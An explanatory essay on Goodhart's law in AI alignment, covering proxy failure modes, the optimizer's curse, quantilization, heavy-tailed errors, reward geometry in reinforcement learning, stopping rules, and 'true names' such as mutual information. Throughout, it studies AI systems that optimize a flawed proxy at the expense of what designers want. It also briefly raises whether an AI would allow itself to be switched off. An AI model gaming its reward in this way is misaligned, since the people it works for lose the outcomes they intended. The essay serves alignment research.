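# Two responses to Goodhart's law: optimizing less, or finding a target that survives optimization

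## What is Goodhart's law, and what are the two responses to it?

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once somebody optimizes it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary management that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The law also matters a great deal in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their designers want, because building an AI system usually means picking something measurable and searching very hard for behaviour that scores well on it.

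Alignment researchers have responded to the problem in two broad ways. Some want systems that optimize less hard, while others want a target exact enough to match what the designer wanted no matter how hard a system optimizes for it.

### The nail factory

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), an essay on why alignment needs basic theory, illustrates Goodhart's law with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and within a few years it was making huge numbers of tiny nails, more like thumbtacks, that were not much use. The planners then rewarded total weight instead, and within a few years the factory was making nails so big and heavy that they were no use either.

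The planners wanted useful nails. The true value, V, is a function that scores each possible action or outcome by how much the designer, here the planners, wants it. A proxy, U, is a measurable quantity that the factory optimizes instead of V. The number of nails and their weight are both proxies, and both were probably decent guides to a factory's usefulness before anyone paid the factory according to them. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for high U, and in the story this pressure causes the damage.

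In AI, training takes the place of the planners' rewards. In the simplest setup, people label a system's outputs good or bad, and training pushes the system towards whatever earns good labels. Wentworth identifies two proxies in this process. First, the labels record what looks good to the labellers, which is not always what is good. Second, the trained system may learn a goal that matched the labels during training but differs from them in other situations. His analogy is evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness but produced humans who use condoms. Neither gap is obviously terrible under light optimization, since most things that look good to people are good. But he expects heavy optimization to produce something like a Potemkin village, a world that looks wonderful but has nothing behind the facade.

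### Measuring optimization pressure

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes measuring optimization pressure in bits. The measure is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached. An outcome in the top half counts as one bit, and an outcome in the top millionth as about 20. Choosing from the top fraction q of the options therefore applies log₂(1/q) bits, and picking the best of 1,000 random candidates applies about 10.

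The count of bits depends on a baseline. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, the baseline is a default distribution over outcomes, which might describe what happens if the agent does nothing. For example, finding the best of 30 legal moves in a chess position counts for about five bits if the default is a random move, but almost none if the default is the play of grandmasters, nearly all of whom would have found it. The count also doesn't include effort, so a result can count for ten bits whether a program searched a thousand candidates or computed the answer directly.

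Machine-learning papers mostly use a related quantity, KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let p be the original distribution over outputs and π the new one. Draw an output y from the new distribution, take the logarithm of how much likelier y has become, and average over many draws:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

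If nothing has changed, the answer is zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Sampling from the top fraction q of a distribution discards every output below the cut and makes each remaining output 1/q times as likely as it was. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 1/q for every draw, so the divergence is log(1/q). For the top thousandth, that is 6.9 nats, which is the same 10 bits as before.

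Best-of-n sampling, where a system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, gives a slightly lower figure. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that its divergence from the original distribution is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. This is less than 6.9 because the best of a thousand draws misses the top thousandth more than a third of the time. Earlier papers had treated this upper bound as the exact value. But if a model has only two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence can't exceed one bit however many samples are drawn, because selection can at most ensure that the better output is always chosen.

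KL divergence is a flawed measure of optimization pressure because it measures how far a model has moved but not in which direction. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that a model can drift in ways unrelated to its reward, which increases KL without optimizing anything, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both in improving the model and in making it worse. They conclude that KL is suitable for comparing different strengths of the same method, but not for comparing different methods.

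### Four ways for a proxy to fail

"Goodhart's law" refers to several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (MIRI, 2018), gives a basketball example of each.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose U equals V plus a random error. Options with a high U then tend to have a high V and also a lucky error, so their V falls short of their U. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, whose height MIRI gives as 6'3". When value and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues derive the size of the shortfall: each extra point of U brings, on average,

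$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

extra points of V. If the error varies as much as the value does, half of every apparent gain is real. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the first version of Garrabrant's scheme, argues that the regressional case isn't Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some merit. Goodhart wrote about a regularity collapsing. Here the scouts' forecast fails, but the link between height and skill is just as strong after they pick their seven-footer as it was before.

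In extremal Goodhart, the correlation between U and the goal breaks down, because very high values of U may occur only in unusual circumstances. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", would have struggled to play. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the correlation can break down. A simplified model may fit the ordinary range well but fail outside it, where terms that were too small to notice start to dominate. Or the rules themselves may change past some point, as when wind too strong for a gauge makes it read low.

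The causal variety occurs only when someone intervenes to raise the proxy U. U is correlated with the goal V but does not cause it, so raising U leaves V unchanged. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that tall people are good at basketball and take up the sport. Selecting skilled players is a way to find tall people, but practicing basketball does not make anyone taller.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. Once scouts select on height, aspiring players have a reason to lie about theirs. The adversary can also come from the optimizer's own search. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, that any sufficiently rich space of options contains some that implement adversarial strategies, so a powerful enough search can find them.

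In the same survey, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimization pressure rises: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. They offer this as a rough rule, not a measurement. If it is even roughly right, a proxy can pass every test at low pressure and still fail at higher pressure through a mechanism the tests could not have triggered.

### The optimizer's curse

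In decision analysis, the regressional case is called the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment from noise alone, even if each estimate is right on average. In their simplest case, three options are each truly worth zero, and the estimates have a standard error of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. It grows with the number of options, to about 1.5 for ten and 3.2 for a thousand.

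Real differences between the options shrink the effect, but by less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) traces the mistake to their simulation. When the true values are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the original 0.22.

The problem gets worse if some estimates are noisier than others. In an example of Yudkowsky's, an agent chooses among ten actions by taking the one with the highest estimated value. Five of the actions are worth 10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard error of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the estimates of them have a standard error of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased.

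The highest estimate among the five good actions will be around 12. A bad action's estimate is below 12 about 63% of the time, so the probability that all five bad actions are below it is about 0.63⁵, or 10%. The other 90% of the time, a bad action has the highest estimate. On average, the agent expects a payoff of nearly 100 and gets about −17. It would have done better here by ignoring its estimates and picking at random, which averages −5.

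Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian analysis as a remedy. It starts from a prior belief about what actions are usually worth and moves each estimate towards that belief, adjusting noisy estimates more than precise ones. (A paper on decision trees reached much the same method a year later, as one of its authors recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog.) Suppose the agent believes, correctly, that the ten actions average −5 with a standard deviation of 15. An estimate of 100 for one of the noisy actions then shrinks to about −3, while an estimate of 12 for one of the precise ones barely changes. With these adjusted estimates, the agent picks a good action almost every time.

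But this remedy works only if the agent knows how imprecise each estimate is. If it thinks all ten are equally precise, the correction shrinks them all by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change and the agent again chooses a bad action 90% of the time. Demski and Garrabrant raise the same worry more generally. They point out that Bayesian estimates are often impossible to compute in the cases that matter, and can be trusted only if the prior reflects the world well enough.

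Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the optimizer's curse as it applies to a designer's attempt to write down V. The designer's mistakes act as the noise. Anything the written version, U, overrates rises in the ranking, and a harder search is more likely to land on it. This requires no malice. It also requires no explicit list of options, because adjusting a model step by step towards higher U selects for the same errors. Telling the system to treat U as an uncertain estimate of V helps only as far as the designer gets the uncertainty right, since the search can land on mistakes in that too.

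### Optimize less, or fix the target

One response is to accept that U will be flawed and optimize it less. This is called mild optimization (or soft optimization), which means pursuing a goal without driving its score as high as it will go. Its best-known form is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. *Embedded Agency* presents quantilization as a way to formalize "optimize this some, but don't optimize too much", and discusses it under extremal Goodhart, where it fits best. Typical actions stay inside the range where U and V are correlated, and it takes hard optimization to leave that range. Mild optimization also reduces the regressional shortfall, since weaker selection favors lucky scores less, and it makes a search less likely to produce an adversary. It does very little against causal Goodhart. If U has no influence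 on V, raising U slightly does as little for V as raising it a lot, though it may waste less.

The other response is to keep optimizing hard but replace the target. Wentworth proposes looking for a "true name", a mathematical formulation of a concept that continues to work as intended under strong optimization. Demski and Garrabrant note that none of the four problems would arise for a system that directly optimized what its designers wanted. In principle, then, this response addresses all four, removing the gap between target and goal that extremal and causal failures open up and that an adversary would exploit. Nail makers today are under plenty of pressure and still make good nails, which is mildly encouraging. Wentworth credits competitive markets and reputation, which worked long before anyone had a robust mathematical account of either. He doubts that a similar accident will solve alignment.

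An exact target would not remove the optimizer's curse. In the ten-action example, the agent has the right definition of value but makes errors in estimating how much value each action will bring. A system with a perfect statement of V would still have to predict which actions score well on it, and the harder it searched, the more its choice would favour actions whose value it had overestimated.

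## When does harder optimization of a flawed proxy make things worse?

Some flawed proxies stay useful however hard a system optimizes them, while others lead to terrible results. Which of these happens depends mostly on how common the proxy's largest errors are and which options they affect. This matters for the choice between the two strategies because optimizing less has drawbacks, and a designer only needs to accept them if strong optimization would do harm.

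### A proxy that is close everywhere

Suppose U never differs from V by more than some amount e, on any option at all. Let a be the option with the highest U, and b the option with the highest V. Then

$$V(a) \;\ge\; U(a) - e \;\ge\; U(b) - e \;\ge\; V(b) - 2e$$

The outer steps hold because U and V differ by at most e, and the middle step holds because no option has a higher U than a. So maximizing the proxy loses at most 2e of true value, no matter how many options there are or how hard the search is. If a proxy is accurate to within one point on a 100-point scale, the option with the highest proxy score is within two points of the best one. A two-point loss occurs only if U is a full point too high for a and a full point too low for b.

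A big loss therefore requires a big error somewhere. Wentworth concludes that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalization, not of approximation. Counting nails worked for the kinds of nails factories were already making, but optimizing the count led them to make thumbtacks, for which it didn't work.

It is hard to establish that U is close to V everywhere. Tests usually show that they are close on typical options, or on average, but a strong search picks atypical options. A designer who checks a million outputs and finds no large error has learned very little about an output that turns up once in a billion.

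### When the error is independent of the value

The 2e bound does not depend on how likely large errors are. To account for that likelihood, we can model the regressional case, in which the proxy is U = V + X and the error X is statistically independent of V.

When V and X are both normal with mean zero, Gao and colleagues' formula for the shortfall follows in a few lines. For any constant c, the covariance of V − cU with U is Var(V) − c(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero when c = Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). Jointly normal variables with zero correlation are independent, so with this c, V − cU averages zero whatever the value of U. The average V for a given U is therefore cU, which rises with U because c is positive. If V and X both have a variance of one, the top hundredth of options by U has an average V of 1.9, and the top millionth has an average of 3.5. Selecting directly on V would do better,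 but more selection on U keeps helping. Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, describes such a proxy as inefficient but not doomed.

The result is different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a system keeps only the options whose U is at least a cutoff t. An option worth v passes if its error is at least t − v, so a more valuable option can pass with a smaller error. How much this helps depends on the shape of the error's tail. The table shows how many times more likely an option worth 1 is to pass than an option worth 0.

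| Distribution of the error | Cutoff 3 | Cutoff 5 | Cutoff 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 17 | 110 | 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, P(X ≥ x) = 1/x³ | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

With normal errors, a stricter cutoff makes the better option increasingly likely to pass relative to the worse one. With exponential errors, this advantage stays the same. With power-law errors, it shrinks towards zero, and at a cutoff of 100 the better option is only 3% more likely to pass. Under a power law, an error of 99 is almost as rare as an error of 100, so an extra point of real value hardly improves an option's chance of passing.

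If V's own extreme values are rare enough, the average V of the surviving options falls back towards the average V of the whole pool as the cutoff rises, because options end up being selected for large errors in their favour rather than for high V. Thomas therefore advises optimizing without restraint when the error is light-tailed, and not optimizing too hard when it is heavy-tailed.

### Useless or harmful

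El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate two versions of Goodhart's law. Under the weak law, optimizing the proxy U beyond some point is useless for the goal V, and under the strong law it is harmful. To tell which one applies, they check the correlation between U and V among only the options in the top fraction by U. The weak law applies if that correlation is near zero, and the strong law applies if it is negative.

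In their simplest case, V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. If the error averages 0.1, expected V rises to about 0.90 as selection narrows to the top tenth of options. Stricter selection raises U further but leaves expected V unchanged.

If the error follows a power law instead, expected V rises, then drops sharply and returns to 0.5, the same as for a random choice. The correlation turns negative during the drop, because power-law errors that exceed a higher threshold also tend to exceed it by more. For example, if the error's density falls off as x to the power −3.5 and the cutoff is 4, options with a V of 1 need an error of at least 3 to pass, and those that pass have an average U of 6. Options with a V of 0 need an error of at least 4, and those that pass have an average U of about 6.7, so the highest-scoring options that pass tend to be the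 worse ones.

With normal errors, the correlation also tends to zero, but extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of V's, the correlation stays clearly positive up to roughly 72 bits of selection, and expected V keeps rising even after that. The correlation shrinks only because the survivors' scores bunch together just above the cutoff, where the differences in U are too small to predict V well.

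The distribution of V also matters. When both V and the error follow power laws and V has the thicker tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation approaches one, so the proxy gets better the harder a system selects on it. This is because an extreme score most likely comes from an extremely good option. If the error has the thicker tail, the correlation eventually turns negative, though perhaps not until selection is very strong. In the example they plot, this happens only when the system selects around one option in four million.

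As a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, they suggest selecting a fraction of options no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to V's. If a proxy's correlation with V is 0.9, the rule allows choosing from about the top 49% of options, and if it is 0.99, from about the top 14%. Choosing from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule ignores constants that depend on the exact distributions, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but they suggest that a high correlation is weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimize.

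When a proxy's error is independent of true value, the options that pass a cutoff can't be worse on average than the original pool, because a more valuable option needs less luck to pass. The harm in the strong law is therefore limited to losing earlier gains.

If the proxy's error is not independent of the true value V, expected V can fall without limit as optimization gets harder. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of V, but its tail gets thicker as V gets lower. Strong selection on the proxy U then favors the options with the lowest V, because they are the most likely to have extremely large errors. Knowing the mean and variance of a proxy's error is therefore not enough to rule out this outcome.

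El-Mhamdi and Hoang's toy simulation of a recommender system has errors of this dependent kind. The proxy and the true score use the same formula for a user's satisfaction, but one wrong parameter makes the proxy underestimate how far past recommendations shift the user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the two scores had a correlation of 0.8. The best candidate had a true score of 56,539, while the candidate with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986. The simulation isn't compelling evidence about real recommenders, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge.

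### When the proxy leaves something out

Many proxies fail because they measure only some of the things that matter, which is a more systematic flaw than noise. Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* studies a model of such proxies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. V depends on all of them and U on only some. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one feature means less of another.

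In this model, maximizing U pushes every omitted feature down to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the system could lower it a little without affecting U and spend the freed resources on a feature included in U. That would raise U, so U could not have been at its maximum.

Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, constrained by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True value, V, is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Suppose both features start at 3, so V is 6. Spare resources allow x to rise to about 3.6 without lowering y, which takes V to about 6.6. After that, any further increase in x lowers y by more than it raises x. The proxy reaches its maximum at x = 4.25 and y = 0, where V is only 4.25.

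But if both features start at 2, V starts at 4, and maximizing the proxy leaves the world slightly better off. So driving the omitted features to their minimum isn't always worse than doing nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a technical condition called compactness to derive harm. Neth objects that this condition only implies that optimization would be harmful if the omitted features could fall low enough, and perhaps they can't. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any V with a lower limit, although proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

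Neth replaces it with two conditions. "Minimal Balance" requires that the best achievable state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. If it holds, maximizing the proxy can't reach the best state. "Actual Balance", which is stronger, requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that any achievable state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. If it holds, maximizing the proxy is worse than leaving things alone. The starting point (3, 3) meets this condition, but (2, 2) does not.

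Maximizing U takes the omitted features to their minimum. Actual Balance assumes that such states are worse than today, which is already close to the conclusion that maximizing U makes things worse. The assumption is still plausible for many real proxies. Neth's example is a university department that rewards the number of papers its members publish. More papers might be worth some loss of significance per paper, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance at all.

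Neth argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to apply decision theory by maximizing a function. A function that captures everything we value is too complicated to write down, and a function simple enough to write down will fail under enough optimization. The result concerns only the long run and doesn't show how soon a proxy will fail. Neth accepts that proxies may be fine for those who don't optimize too hard.

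### Why the true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of the rise and fall. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

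Any policy can be represented as a point in a high-dimensional space. The point's coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of these coordinates, each weighted by its reward. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space, and a policy earns more the further its point lies in that direction. The points for all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Karwowski and colleagues measure the distance between two reward functions by the angle between their directions, after removing any parts of the rewards that don't affect how policies rank.

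A walker in a fenced field wants to go north, but her compass is wrong and leads her north-east. At first she also makes progress north. Then she reaches a fence that runs from west-north-west to east-south-east. She follows it east-south-east because that still takes her further in the compass's direction, but every step now takes her slightly south. If the compass had been off by only 20 degrees instead of 45, she would have followed the fence the other way, which leads further north.

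Optimizing a proxy reward works much the same way. The policy moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the polytope, then slides along the face. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is under 90 degrees, the true reward rises on the first stretch, but it can fall on any later one. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy reward climbs less steeply and the true reward becomes more likely to fall. This is why the true reward tends to fall late in optimization, and why a smaller angle between the two rewards makes a fall less likely.

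To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small artificial environments: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and randomly generated processes. They drew pairs of random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies at various distances from it. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. That figure includes any drop, however small, and the proxies weren't designed to be good, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. The experiments do establish that the effect is common without an adversary or unusual noise.

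### Knowing when to stop

If the true reward rises before it falls, an obvious remedy is to stop in time. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this is possible for someone who knows an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each step, divide the gain in proxy reward by the distance moved in the space of frequencies. Then compare the result with the steepest rate at which the proxy can rise in any direction, and stop as soon as

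$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} \;<\; \sin(\theta) \times \text{steepest possible rate}$$

Along the fence, the walker moves in the compass's direction at 0.38 of her rate in the open field. If she knows the compass could be off by up to 45 degrees, the threshold is sin 45°, or 0.71, so she stops at the fence. If she wrongly believes it is off by at most 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.34, so she carries on and loses ground.

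The rule prevented a drop in every one of their experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when θ was small. The rule is designed for the worst case, so it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ would start to fall, even if most of them would still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective that gives the best worst case among all policies, not just those along one training path. It rewards movement in the proxy's direction and penalizes movement at right angles to it, with a penalty proportional to tan θ.

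This guarantee depends on θ, which they suggest estimating from the amount of training data behind a learned reward, or from occasional expensive checks such as expert judgement. Overestimating θ is safe but gives up some reward, while underestimating it can, in the worst case, be as bad as never stopping. Language-model training commonly uses a KL penalty instead to limit how far the policy moves, which needs no estimate of θ but offers no such guarantee.

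Neth considers a looser approach, called "chill optimization", in which people build the best proxy they can, optimize it until true value starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. They don't need to know the angle, only whether things are getting better or worse. Even that may be hard to tell, because harm can be delayed and things can get worse for reasons unrelated to the optimization. With an AI system, people must also assume that it will let them switch it off.

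Changing the proxy continuously has a stronger guarantee in theory. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this leads to the true optimum if the proxy always tracks the features where a change affects V the most and the least per unit of resources. Neth points out that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on V, and anyone who could do that wouldn't need a proxy.

### One example, both strategies

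A small example in Gans (2026), *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, lets us compare the strategies directly. A language model can produce three outputs, A, B and C. The proxy is a weighted average of an output's true acceptability (weight 0.6) and a spurious score unrelated to acceptability (weight 0.4).

| Output | Base probability | True acceptability (V) | Spurious score | Proxy (U) |
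|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On the model's ordinary outputs, the proxy correlates strongly with true acceptability, at about 0.88. But the rare output C has the highest proxy score and the lowest acceptability. A system that imitates the base distribution has an expected acceptability of 0.743, while a system that maximizes the proxy always produces C and gets 0.4. The 2e bound holds, but it permits a large loss. The largest gap between U and V is 0.28, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.56 relative to the best output, and the maximizer loses 0.5.

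Sampling from the top half of the base distribution, as ranked by the proxy, does better than either. The top half consists of all of C's 0.02 and 0.48 of A's probability, so expected acceptability is (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.9)/0.5 = 0.88. This is what a quantilizer does, and it limits the damage because no output can become more than twice as likely as it was. The result depends on the fraction:

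| Sample from | Optimization pressure | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (imitation) | 0 bits | 0.743 |
| Top 50% | 1 bit | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.80 |
| Top 4% | 4.6 bits | 0.65 |
| Top 2% or less | 5.6 bits or more | 0.40 |

One bit of selection is about right here, and beyond about four bits the system would do better not to optimize at all. No one can locate that point from the proxy scores alone.

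Raising the weight on true acceptability from 0.60 to 0.62 improves the proxy slightly. The proxy scores become 0.634 for A, 0.486 for B and 0.628 for C. The maximizer switches to A and gets 0.9, the best possible result, while sampling from the top half gets 0.89. This small change takes the maximizer from the worst output to the best one but barely affects the system that optimizes less. The maximizer switches at a weight of about 0.615, and a designer who can't tell whether the proxy's weight is above or below that loses very little by sampling.

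## What would a target that survives strong optimization be?

A target can survive strong optimization only if every option that scores highly on it is also something the designer wants. The 2e bound means that the target can be imperfect, but it must be close to V on every option. Researchers have suggested either finding an exact mathematical formulation of the concept the designer has in mind or building a system that is uncertain about its target and learns more about it over time.

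### The case for true names

Wentworth argues for exact formulations in *Why Agent Foundations?*. He says the trouble with training a system on human labels extends to other plans, because any plan for a powerful AI involves optimizing strongly for something. Rough proxies are therefore liable to break wherever a plan relies on them.

Wentworth disagrees with the many people who think Goodhart's law is unavoidable because every measure is an imperfect proxy for something. As a counterexample, he points out that engineers who secure electronic equipment have a formulation of "leaks no information" that holds up under any amount of optimization. That makes it a true name, and he thinks researchers should look for true names for the concepts that alignment depends on. His example doesn't show that those concepts have true names, though it does refute the general argument that nothing can.

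### Zero correlation and zero mutual information

In Wentworth's example, engineers are building a device that handles secrets, and they worry that an eavesdropper could learn something from the radio waves it gives off. They design it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary later extracts information from the radio signal anyway, using fourth-order statistics. Zero correlation was a proxy for zero leakage, and it failed under the adversary's optimization pressure.

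For example, let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the radio signal be Y = X². Both X and XY (which equals X³) average zero, because the values −1 and 1 cancel, so X and Y have zero covariance and zero correlation. But an eavesdropper who receives Y = 0 knows the secret exactly, and one who receives Y = 1 can narrow it down to two values. Overall, the signal raises the eavesdropper's chance of guessing the secret from 1/3 to 2/3.

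Correlation misses this because it detects only straight-line relationships. X² and Y² are always equal, so the correlation between them is 1. Computing that correlation involves averaging X²Y², a product of four factors, which makes it a fourth-order statistic.

In *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, Wentworth imagines the statistician Karl Pearson proposing the square of his correlation coefficient as a measure of how much information one variable contains about another. This proxy has some sensible properties. For jointly normal variables, zero correlation guarantees that neither variable contains any information about the other. An engineer who had worked only with jointly normal signals would have no reason to doubt the measure.

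Mutual information is the measure that works for every kind of signal. It is the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were unrelated:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

In the example, three pairs of values are possible, each with probability 1/3. The pairs (−1, 1) and (1, 1) each contribute ⅓ log₂ 1.5, or 0.195 bits, and the pair (0, 0) contributes ⅓ log₂ 3, or 0.528 bits. The total is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to specify the secret.

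Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if p(x,y) = p(x)p(y) for every pair of values. In that case, receiving the signal doesn't change the eavesdropper's beliefs about the secret. By the data processing inequality, no computation on Y can produce something with more information about X than Y has. So if a signal has zero information about the secret, even a very clever adversary can't extract any from it. Wentworth uses the same theorem in *The Telephone Theorem* to show that a message passed along a chain of people can only lose information about the original.

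### Does the example hold up?

One of several objections readers raised to the essay's radio example came from a commenter called TLW, who argued that nobody can build such a device, or know that they had. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin three times, and both get heads, heads, tails. Estimating mutual information from those flips gives 0.92 bits, as much as the real leak above, although the coins are independent. More data would shrink the estimate but could never prove that the true figure is zero. In a physical device it almost certainly isn't zero, because the parts affect each other slightly and those effects won't cancel exactly.

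Wentworth replied that small errors are fine if they stay small everywhere, which is the point of the 2e bound. For leaks, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives a similar guarantee. If a signal contains I bits of information about a secret, it can raise an adversary's chance of guessing the secret by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\, I}$$

For a thousandth of a bit, this is less than two percentage points, whatever method the adversary uses. Low correlation doesn't guarantee this. In the example above, the correlation was exactly zero and the adversary's chance still doubled. The most useful difference between a true name and a proxy seems to me to be that getting close to zero mutual information is nearly as good as reaching it, whereas even zero correlation may achieve nothing. The tolerance has to cover everything the device ever emits, because a thousandth of a bit per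 operation could add up to a whole bit after a thousand operations.

TLW answered that a finite sample can't establish even an approximate figure for a device whose workings are unknown. Wentworth compared this to the halting problem. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but programmers still write programs without infinite loops. TLW replied that programmers can read their code, while nobody has that kind of access to the laws of physics. Another commenter took a position in between, which I find the most convincing. Engineers do know roughly how their hardware works, and a thick enough lead wall will bring the signal below whatever tolerance they choose. Their confidence then comes mostly from knowing how lead blocks radio waves, with measurements as a check.

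A different commenter pointed out that two signals can each contain no information about a secret but reveal it together. Suppose the eavesdropper can also measure how much electricity the device uses. The secret is one bit of a key, the power use is high or low at random, and the radio signal is 1 whenever exactly one of the other two is 1. (This operation is called exclusive or, or XOR.) The four possible cases are equally likely:

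| Key bit | Power use | Radio signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A radio signal of 1 is equally likely with either key bit, so the radio signal alone reveals nothing about the key. Neither does the power use alone, but anyone who measures both can work out the key. Engineers who checked each signal separately would find zero mutual information with the key both times and wrongly conclude that the device was safe.

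The remedy is to apply the condition to everything the adversary can observe, taken together. If K is the key, P the power use and R the radio signal, then

$$I(K;\,P,R) = I(K;P) + I(K;R \mid P) = 0 + 1$$

where the last term is the information that the radio adds for someone who already knows the power use. So mutual information does detect this leak, provided the engineers think to include the power line. The objection is a good one against the condition as Wentworth worded it, which covered only the radio signal, but the concept itself survives.

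XOR is also what makes one-time pads secure. A one-time pad encrypts a message by XORing each of its bits with a random key bit. Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, uses it as an example of a combined string that by itself reveals nothing about either original string. But if the sender uses the same key for two messages, an eavesdropper can XOR the two encrypted texts, which cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two messages. Wentworth notes that the one-time pad seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. But he adds that people also repeatedly got encryption wrong, often with disastrous results, because without a theory it's hard to tell which parts of a method matter.

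A sound encryption method can still leak secrets when it is implemented. The Register's *Stealing secret crypto-keys from PCs using leaked radio emissions* (2015) describes how Daniel Genkin and three colleagues at Tel Aviv University extracted private keys from laptops running GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. The team sent the laptop messages chosen so that, during decryption, particular patterns in the key would produce recognizable radio emissions. The attack took a few seconds and used a receiver small enough to hide inside pita bread. Genkin had earlier recovered 4,096-bit keys from the sound a computer makes while decrypting.

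One commenter used this kind of gap to work out what a true name can and can't do. Engineers can overlook an output, such as vibration or magnetic coupling between two components, or they can know about an output but fail to foresee how somebody might exploit it. Zero mutual information rules out every way of exploiting the outputs they know about, but it can only suggest where to look for the ones they have missed. The commenter concluded that true names can't make a design secure against unlimited optimization, though any convincing argument for a design's safety will probably need them.

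Wentworth thought this was basically right. He added that a proof from stated assumptions rules out many unforeseen problems at once, and that if a proven property fails in practice, engineers learn that one of their assumptions is false.

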